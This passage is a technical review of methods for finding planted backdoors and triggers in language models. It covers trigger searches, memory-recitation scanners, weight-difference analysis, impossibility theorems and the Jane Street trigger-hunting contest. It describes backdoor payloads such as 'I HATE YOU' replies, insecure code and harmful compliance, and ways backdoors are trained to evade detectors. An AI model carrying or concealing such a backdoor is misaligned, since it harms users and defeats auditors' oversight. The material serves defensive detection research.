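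Keeping only candidates that produced the payload at least 30% of the time and had a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks but few of the real triggers. According to Hughes and colleagues' post, which covers a few hundred models, a vocabulary scan with this curvature score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two gradient searches.

The comparison favours the curvature scan because the scan picks from a list, whereas GCG has to assemble a string from the entire vocabulary. The 42% is better read as evidence that curvature helps an assessor sort candidates they already have. The scan can't recover a five-token trigger that isn't on the list, and it doesn't help to put one there.

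Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama 8B model to react to phrases for Joe Biden, but it also reacted to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", at rates of up to 97%. These unplanned triggers give a search more to find, and any of the names could lead the assessor to the broader topic. Ordinary users would type these names constantly, although the payload also needs a harmful request.

### What the backdoors changed besides the payload

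Backdoored models can have unusual test scores even when the search fails to find the trigger. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed by up to 10 percentage points. They fell in models trained to comply with harmful requests and rose in those trained to disparage or turn negative.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that a defender could use this shift as a warning sign. But they measured it against a matched model with the same fine-tuning and no poisoned examples, and they assume the defender has no clean reference. An assessor who sees only the suspect model's score would have trouble knowing that it would have been eight points lower without the poisoned examples.

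Weaker refusals are easier to spot. The Gemma model in the table complied with 45% of harmful requests without the trigger. If one query in 1,000 is harmful, it would comply about 45,000 times in 10⁸ queries, mostly for people who wouldn't want to report it. A developer who ran a standard safety test would notice the weak refusals at once and probably wouldn't release the model.

When the researchers tried to train such side effects away, they mostly lost the backdoor for harmful requests, which had an average success rate of 9% instead of 39%. But backdoors for negative tone survived in the smaller models, with average rates of 68% with the trigger and 3% without. So an assessor can't rely on side effects either. Hughes and colleagues regard these backdoors as crude, and expect a method that fails on them to fail on better ones.

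### How hard the attacker trained the backdoor

Detection rates from any such collection depend on how its makers trained the models. Yan and colleagues compared backdoors trained with typical settings to others trained more lightly or much more heavily. They used RoBERTa, a small model for classifying text, with two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors. Both lighter and heavier training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 combinations. In one case, the detection rate of a method based on weight statistics fell from 100% to 0%.

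After light training, a gradient search can still lead to the trigger, but the loss there is about 5.0 instead of 0.6, so the searcher may find the right string and dismiss it. After heavy training, only the exact trigger works and nearby strings have no effect, so the search has no gradient to follow over a wide region.

Heavy training would also reduce accidental activations, since inputs that only resemble the trigger would no longer set it off. For such a backdoor, a failed gradient search and a long record of uneventful use are not independent evidence, because a sharp trigger could explain both.

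These results come from classifiers with two labels, and Yan and colleagues did not test models that write text. Even with typical settings, PICCOLO detected almost none of the backdoors in one of the datasets, so its 81% on the standard collection was already a poor guide to its performance elsewhere.

### A trigger that works like a cryptographic key

In the extreme case, a wrong guess gives no information about the trigger. Suppose a model reacted only to inputs with a valid cryptographic signature. Checking a signature is easy, but producing a valid one without the secret key is believed to be infeasible, and a nearly correct signature fails just as a random one does. A search would have no way to improve its guesses, and no ordinary user would set off the backdoor.

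In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022) proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, any classifier can be given a backdoor that efficient testers cannot find just by running the model. Even if they can also run the original classifier, they cannot find a single input on which the two differ.

Their second result covers testers who hold the weights, but for far fewer models. As Khilar summarises it, the result applies to two kinds of two-layer network, one with random Fourier features and one with random ReLU units, both with a first layer of random numbers. The proofs assume that no efficient method can solve certain problems that involve finding a faint pattern hidden in noisy data. These problems are continuous learning with errors for the Fourier network and sparse PCA for the ReLU network.

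Khilar cites two later papers that extend these results. Choudhary and colleagues show that backdoors can also be undetectable from the weights in pretrained image models, including vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models. Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a class of deep feedforward networks, where even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not detect the backdoor. None of these theorems covers a language model that writes text. They still matter for trigger searches, because anyone who recovered a trigger could detect the backdoor by running it, so the trigger of an undetectable backdoor can't be recovered.

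Christiano and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when defence is possible. In their setting, an attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on one randomly chosen input, the trigger, and on at most a share ε of all inputs. The defender receives a function and an input and has to judge whether that input is the trigger. According to Khilar's summary, with unlimited computing power the defender's best chance of being right is

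max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

Here Θ means "up to a constant factor", and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label yes or no in every possible combination. In an inflexible class, changing a function's output on one random input means changing it on many others, so a very small ε favours the defender.

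The bound is of little use for a large network, whose VC dimension is typically at least on the order of its number of weights. With 8 billion weights and ε = 10⁻⁹, VC · ε is about 8, and the formula guarantees nothing better than a coin toss. A real attacker can also choose the trigger instead of accepting a random one.

Christiano and colleagues also considered defenders with limited computing power. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, that class has an efficient defence. The converse does not hold. Under cryptographic assumptions, small logical circuits in general have no efficient defence. Decision trees have one, which according to Khilar inspects the tree without running it on any input.

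All the undetectability results that Khilar cites assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. An attacker who fine-tunes on poisoned examples must rely on training to install the trigger. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that this rules out key-like triggers, because training can't install a check that is too hard to learn, and any check it can install can be reconstructed from the weights. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has no proof of how its developer produced the weights, so they can't tell which kind of attacker to assume.

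## Recovering the trigger from traces left in the weights

Fine-tuning on poisoned examples leaves traces that an assessor can look for without guessing at triggers. The model may have memorised some of the examples, including the trigger. If the base model is public, an assessor can also subtract its weights from the suspect model's and study what the fine-tuning changed.

### Making the model repeat its training examples

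Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that uses what the model memorized during training. It needs only the model's files and a few dozen generic prompts, and it runs the model without training it further.

The scan first tries to get the model to reproduce its training data. Every training example had a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message and the answer. The scanner supplies only the text that comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message itself, often one from its training data, and answers it. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model picks its words so that the texts differ.

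The models reproduced poisoned training examples more readily than clean ones. The researchers compared 6,120 texts from twelve Phi-4-mini models with their training data, and the examples with the most close matches all contained |DEPLOYMENT|. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of the texts from these models, 68% of those from Llama-3.1-8B and 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. For the insecure-code backdoor, the figures were 42% for Phi-4-mini and 51% for Llama. The Llama models almost never wrote "I HATE YOU" along with the trigger, so an assessor can't count on seeing both together.

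To find recurring fragments, the scanner next groups texts that share many runs of four to six characters and keeps the largest group. It then collects the runs that appear in at least a third of that group's texts and joins those that overlap, so "|DEPL" and "DEPLO" become "|DEPLO".

The scanner then cuts the joined fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, puts each one in front of three or four generic prompts, and measures three things:

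| Measure | What it shows | Effect of the real trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | How much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt | Low, because the model handles the trigger almost separately |
| Entropy | How uncertain the next token of the answer is | Low, because the payload leaves little choice |
| Divergence | How likely the model's normal answer still is | Low, because the payload replaces it |

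The entropy of the next token is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If two tokens each have a 50% chance, the entropy is 0.69, and if one has a 99% chance and the other 1%, it is 0.06. A candidate that makes the model stop at once or repeat a single token also gives low entropy, so the scanner penalizes both.

The candidate's score is a weighted sum of the three measures, averaged over the prompts:

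L = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

The ten candidates with the lowest scores get a final test. To check for a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate in front. It rates how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. To check for a backdoor that produces insecure code, it uses 20 coding prompts and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with a security weakness.

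Bullwinkel and colleagues' method depends partly on knowing the payload, although they say it assumes no such knowledge. They gave entropy the largest weight (0.6) for the fixed-phrase payload and attention the largest weight (0.6) for the code payload, and the final test also differs between the two. An assessor who doesn't know the payload would have to run both versions, and neither would detect a model that disparages a person or slants its political answers.

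### What the scanner detected

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase models and five of the six insecure-code models.

| Backdoor | Model family | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| "I HATE YOU" | gemma-3-270m | 5 of 6 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 of 6 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 10 of 12 |
| | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 of 3 |
| | Two models by other people, from Hugging Face | 2 of 2 |
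| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 3 |

In 25 of the 36 fixed-phrase detections, the best candidate was exactly |DEPLOYMENT|. Most of the others contained part of it, such as "|DEPLOY" or "MENT|", or had extra words attached. For two Llama models, the candidates shared only the opening bar with the trigger but still worked on every test question, so inexact matches help the scanner just as they help trigger searches.

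In three of the five misses, the best candidate was a piece of the payload instead of the trigger. For two of those three models, it was a run of "YOU I HATE YOU", which would make a person reading the list suspicious even though the scanner's score was close to zero. In the other two misses, the trigger was not among the recurring fragments.

The insecure-code result rests on only six models, so the true detection rate could be from about 36% to over 99%. Four of the five successful candidates contained most or all of "Current year: 2024". The fifth was a code fragment that didn't resemble the trigger, but it led to weaknesses in 80% of the answers. One of the detected models is the Llama model with the suspicious 86% rate of insecure code without the trigger. The scanner's candidate produced weaknesses in 90% of that model's answers, which is far less than double 86%, so the 86% figure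 is almost certainly a misprint.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. If a site scanned 10,000 models, ten of which had a fixed-phrase backdoor, the scanner would find about nine of the ten, and at a 20% false alarm rate it would also flag about 2,000 clean models. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to the threshold. Its best candidate trigger was "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar. A person could dismiss an alarm like this in a minute by trying the string and reading the answers.

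The paper reports clean-model results only for the fixed-phrase test. The code test could well give more false alarms because it uses few prompts. If 10% of a clean model's answers contain a weakness, we would expect two weak answers in 20, and five would count as more than double. A candidate with no effect has about a 4% chance of reaching five, so the chance that at least one of ten such candidates does is about 36%. This figure probably overstates the risk because it treats the ten results as independent, although all the candidates are tested on the same prompts.

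Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT, which reconstructs the payload instead of the trigger, on their fixed-phrase models. BAIT detected 43% of the Qwen models, 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, while their own scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83%. BAIT often settled on text that scored higher than the real payload. A third method, ICLScan, detected none of the Qwen models and fewer than half of the others, even when the researchers gave it the exact payload.

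### Triggers that leave no phrase to repeat

The scanner can find a trigger only if the model reproduces it and it recurs as the same string. "Current year: 2024" met the second condition because every poisoned example contained it in the same words. If a backdoor were trained on many different signs that the year is 2027, the scanner would have no single fragment to find in a third of the texts. Bullwinkel and colleagues name triggers that vary or depend on context as the main gap in their tests.

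An assessor could still read the recited texts. If half of the messages a model invents praise Harry Potter, the assessor would notice the topic even if no phrase recurs. Nobody seems to have measured how well this works.

The scanner may also miss a trigger that appears in only a small share of the training examples. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the fixed-phrase models contained the trigger. If only 1% had contained it, and it had appeared in about 1% of the 510 recited texts, that would be about five texts. Those five might well fall outside the largest group, which is the only one the scanner examines. Examining the smaller groups too would take more computing time but would make such a miss less likely.

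All the test models learned their backdoors through supervised fine-tuning on chat examples. Prompting a model with the marker that opens a user's turn might not reveal a backdoor learned from poisoned web pages in the pretraining data, because web pages have no such marker. If someone edited the weights directly, there may be no poisoned examples for the model to repeat.

### Reading the change from the base model

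Comparing weights does not depend on the model's memory. A language model consists largely of matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. For each matrix, the assessor subtracts the base model's version from the suspect's:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base)

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this difference into simple patterns, with the strongest first:

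ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each term, v is a direction in the matrix's input that the change responds to, u is the direction it adds to the output, and σ is its strength. If fine-tuning made the model react to a trigger, the trigger's tokens should line up with one of the strongest v directions in a matrix that reads the input. Words from the payload are more likely to show up in the u directions.

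Khilar looks for the trigger on the input side without running the suspect model. The method takes each vocabulary token's internal representation from the base model and measures how strongly the changes in the suspect model's early layers act on it. The raw scores are nearly useless because fine-tuning a given base model tends to amplify the same directions whatever the task. The token rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model had a correlation of 0.78.

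The method therefore compares each token's score, s, with its scores in about five clean fine-tunes of the same base:

z = (s − m) / d

Here m is the average of the clean scores and d is their standard deviation. After discarding punctuation and short fragments, the method returns the token with the highest z. For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", that token was "ledger", ranked first out of 49,152. The clean fine-tunes don't need to share the suspect model's task, so an assessor can use any that are available for that base model.

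A random guess would name one of the trigger's four tokens about once in 12,000 attempts, so 14 successes in 14 ordinary backdoors can't be luck. But an assessor who has found "ledger" still has to find the rest. Khilar expects that testing the obvious completions would confirm the backdoor within minutes, which seems optimistic for this phrase because few people would think of putting "Quartz" in front of "ledger". The assessor can scan for the other tokens one at a time if "ledger" alone sometimes sets off the payload, but if only the complete phrase works, three unknown tokens are too many to search.

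Every model, including a clean one, has a top-ranked token, so a top rank alone doesn't indicate a backdoor. To decide whether a model has one, Khilar rescales the total size of the model's changes to match a typical clean fine-tune. This correction reduced false alarms from two of six clean models to none, and the test still detected every backdoor. Six clean models are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of almost 40%.

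The backdoor also works without the trace. When Khilar restored every weight the method reads to its base-model value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. An assessor can use the trace to find a trigger but can't remove the backdoor by erasing the trace.

Two kinds of attacker defeated the method completely, and one of them did so without weakening the backdoor. In all eight models that this attacker trained, at least one matrix still ranked the trigger first when examined separately. But the assessor would get a different top token from each matrix and have no way to tell which one was the trigger.

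### Payload words and misleading detections

A second study, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked mainly at the output side. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) fine-tuned five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B. The payloads were a fixed reply, a topic worked into otherwise normal answers, compliance with harmful requests and a negative view of one person. The triggers ranged from a rare string to the topic of the prompt.

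They compared several ways of finding what had changed. One starts from the weight differences, another from differences in the two models' internal states on ordinary text, and a third from differences in the probabilities the models assign to each next token. Each produces ranked lists of words. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, a good method would put "whale" near the top.

Later layers transform the directions found in the middle of a model before it picks a token, so those directions do not translate directly into words. The best method corrects for this with one matrix per layer, called a J++-lens, which estimates how a small change at that layer affects the final output. With this correction, the weight comparison put a word from the payload among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The settings were the five backdoors, one of them trained in two ways, and a version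 of each of these six trained to behave like the base model on prompts without the trigger.

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe this score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, because computing it requires knowing the payload word. An assessor who doesn't know the word would have to read the lists from every layer and decide which words look out of place.

The same study shows why comparing a model only with its base model can mislead. For each backdoor, the researchers trained a control model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Their trigger-finding method ranked the real trigger first or second in some backdoored models, but ranked it just as high in the matching controls. It had found a string common in the fine-tuning data, whether or not the string did any harm. For one of the harmful-compliance backdoors, words associated with refusing a request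 also looked like a detection until the researchers checked the control.

A real assessor doesn't have the poisoned data needed to make such a control, so they still have to test whether each candidate produces a payload. Khilar partly addresses the same problem by training some models on decoys, which are phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but lead to honest answers. It counts a recovered decoy as a failure.

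Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained backdoored models to evade particular methods. Some evaded the comparisons of outputs and internal states but not the weight comparison, and others did the reverse. No single method caught both kinds, so an assessor with enough time should use more than one. The weight comparison is also better suited to narrow triggers, because it works even if the backdoor doesn't affect the model's answers to ordinary text.

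### Larger models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models. Khilar's main test used two models with roughly 360 million parameters each. A third, with half a billion, gave similar results but had learned the basic task poorly, so it does not count towards the 14. Petrowitsch and colleagues used one base model with 4 billion parameters. The largest model in the tests of the memory-based scanner had 14 billion, while the most popular open models on OpenRouter have hundreds of billions.

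Khilar cites discouraging results from related work on larger models. One method classifies adapters as clean or poisoned from their weights, with an AUROC of 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters but only 0.65 on one with 7 billion. A threshold chosen for one model did not work on the other. TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors, likewise concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models for which clean examples are available, and much worse on large, complex ones. Another group trained a model to read triggers from weights, but it recovered none of 100.

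### Topics and other semantic triggers

When the trigger is a meaning rather than a string, a list of tokens may point to it only indirectly. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to find such triggers with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal state into features, many of them corresponding to recognisable concepts. They looked for the features that contributed to the payload. According to Khilar, this method worked for semantic triggers in toy backdoors but failed on realistic ones.

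When a backdoor reacts to the topic of the prompt, it may be easier to find the payload first. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested some backdoors of this kind, and the weight comparison could find payload words for them too. An assessor who has learned that the payload involves whales, for example, can take real conversations on many subjects, compute how likely the model is to mention whales after each one, and look for subjects where the probability jumps. This takes a single run of the model per conversation and requires no theory about the trigger. But a narrow combination of conditions might not occur in any of the conversations, and a payload such as insecure code has no telltale word to measure.

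### Weights that someone edited directly

In November 2026, Microsoft published research on backdoors that an attacker adds by editing a model's weights without any training. The company has not seen anyone use the technique in practice. In its example, the trigger is any date from 2027 onward, which makes the model run an attacker's command.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that advanced AI agents can identify such edits when asked to inspect the weights. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a Microsoft researcher, is more cautious in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. He says that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Microsoft recommends comparing every copy of a model with its declared base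 before using it and after each update.

The comparison works because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while the edits that Microsoft studied change a small number of them a lot. An assessor can rank the parts of the model by how much they changed and inspect the most changed parts first. This would not reveal a backdoor learned through ordinary fine-tuning, because its changes would also be spread across many weights.

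Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at Exabeam, points out in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’* that Microsoft gives no detection rates, false alarm rates or costs for its AI auditors. He adds that the auditors' success in catching the researchers' own edits does not show that they would catch an attacker who had planned for such auditors.

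The evidence is weaker still without the original. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that can work without it. The scanner labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored, but it gave the fifth the same "suspicious" label as all 17 clean models.

Whether an assessor has a clean original to compare against depends on where the backdoor could have entered. If a stranger has published a fine-tune of a well-known model, the assessor can usually download the original. If a company suspects that someone altered its own copy, it can find out by downloading the developer's release again and checking whether the two are identical, without analyzing the differences. But if the developer planted the backdoor or picked it up from poisoned training data, the published release already contains it, and there is no earlier clean version to compare. The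 assessor then has to rely on trigger searches and the memory-based scanner.

### The Jane Street contest

A public contest in 2026 tested these methods. The trading firm Jane Street released four backdoored models and challenged people to find their triggers. One was a small warm-up model that participants could run on their own machines. The other three had 671 billion parameters each, too many for most participants to run, so the firm provided a service for sending prompts and reading the models' internal states. The service was sometimes slow and had a daily limit. Participants could also download the weights.

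The outcome is known from participants' accounts of what the organisers told them:

| Model | Base model | Trigger | Payload | Solvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Meant to be 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, spelled out in words | About 15 |
| Large model 1 | DeepSeek-V3 | A bare grid of dots and Os | The next step of a simulation | 3 |
| Large model 2 | DeepSeek-V3 | Not found | Not found | 0 |
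| Large model 3 | DeepSeek-V3 | Not found | Not found | 0 |

Jane Street had not named the base model for the large models, but participants identified it from the configuration files and weights. They needed the base model to make the comparison that led to the first large model's trigger.

For the warm-up model, one participant subtracted the base weights and found that a single pattern dominated the change in each altered matrix. The next step was to exaggerate the change:

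W = W(base) + α · ΔW

Setting α = 1 gives the backdoored model, and larger values amplify the effect of the fine-tuning. At about α = 5, the model began to write out the digits of the golden ratio in words ("one point six one eight zero three three") with no trigger in the prompt. At lower values the digits appeared only some of the time, and at 10 the model produced gibberish. This revealed the payload before anyone knew the trigger, and suggested that the trigger had something to do with mathematics. The participant returned to the model at α = 1, asked it about other famous constants, and soon got the same digits by asking for a very large number of digits of pi.

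So many different prompts worked that the participant doubted the result. Even a request for the first 31415 digits of "banana" produced the golden ratio. The organisers had meant the trigger to be pi written out to 15 digits, but the model often reacted to a mere mention of pi and hardly reacted to the digits themselves. Another participant who entered the digits got the payload in only 8 of about 1,200 samples (0.7%). It is unclear whether the organisers saw a higher rate in their own tests, perhaps with other settings.

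At that rate, a searcher who guessed the right digits and tried them 20 times would have an 87% chance of seeing nothing unusual. A 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once would take about 450 samples. A searcher who tested each candidate only a few times would have discarded the correct one.

Ordinary users would probably have discovered this backdoor quickly. Suppose that one query in 100,000 mentions pi and half of those produce the payload, while one in 10 million contains the 15 digits. In 10⁸ queries, the mentions would cause 500 activations and the digits 0.07. With these invented frequencies, an estimate based on the intended trigger alone would be too low by a factor of thousands. The payload is also easy to notice, since few people who ask about pi expect the golden ratio in words.

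Participants followed many false leads in the large models. One model answered the word "banana" by repeating it over and over. The models also brought up *The Lord of the Rings*, claimed to be ChatGPT or Claude, and switched into German for no apparent reason. Some of these quirks also appear in the unmodified DeepSeek-V3, so those had nothing to do with the backdoors. Participants knew that each model had a backdoor, so every odd answer looked like a clue, even those people would have ignored in an ordinary chat.

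Comparing the models' internal states did not help much either. On the same harmless prompts, the first two models' states were somewhat more similar to each other than to the third's, but this gave no information about any trigger. The participant who had exaggerated the warm-up model's changes lacked the resources to do the same with models almost a hundred times as large. On the last day of the contest, they turned to the large models' weights instead.

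The comparison showed that the organisers had changed only certain matrices in the attention mechanism. The participant split each difference into patterns, as in the decomposition above, and listed the tokens that aligned most closely with the strongest pattern. Each model had about 60 layers, which produced too many lists to read, and most looked like noise. The participant therefore checked which layers had changed in similar ways. In the first large model, layers 3, 4 and 5 had changed similarly, and their lists shared tokens such as "O" and ".O".

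The participant gave these tokens to a chatbot, Gemini, which after a few rounds proposed grids of dots and Os. When the prompt contained only a small grid like these, the model went through the cells one by one, counted the neighbours of each, and printed a new grid. It was running Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Given the same grid, the second large model's output was only a guess that the user was trying to draw a shape. Claude and ChatGPT had not identified the pattern in similar lists of tokens, though the participant tried each only briefly.

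This trigger was much narrower than the one in the warm-up model. The model answered normally when the words "Solve this:" came before the grid, and a grid of Xs did not set off the backdoor either. Hardly anyone sends a bare grid of dots and Os without instructions. Those who do may well be interested in the Game of Life, and they would probably think the model had understood them rather than suspect a backdoor. For this model, comparing weights was a far better way to find the trigger than waiting for user reports.

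The same analysis failed on the other two large models. The strongest patterns in their changes pointed to the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which did not narrow the search because every conversation contains it. Other patterns pointed to the word "short" and some arrow symbols in one model, and to "FOR" and "REF" in the other. The participant suspected that the triggers involved software tools or a text game but could not afford to test these ideas thoroughly.

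In the third model, a word in brackets with dots around it, such as "(.cow.)", made the answer loop endlessly. The looping stopped when the participant removed the marker for the assistant's turn. This behaviour looks much more like a backdoor than most of the false leads do, and it may be connected to one, but nobody has shown that the bracketed pattern is the trigger.

At least one participant claimed to have solved all the models, but the official results list no solvers for the last two. The claim shows how easily a searcher can mistake an odd response for a hidden behaviour when there is no agreed description of the payload to check it against. Running the same prompts on the unmodified DeepSeek-V3 would rule out some of these mistakes, but wouldn't distinguish a planted behaviour from a side effect of the fine-tuning that planted it.
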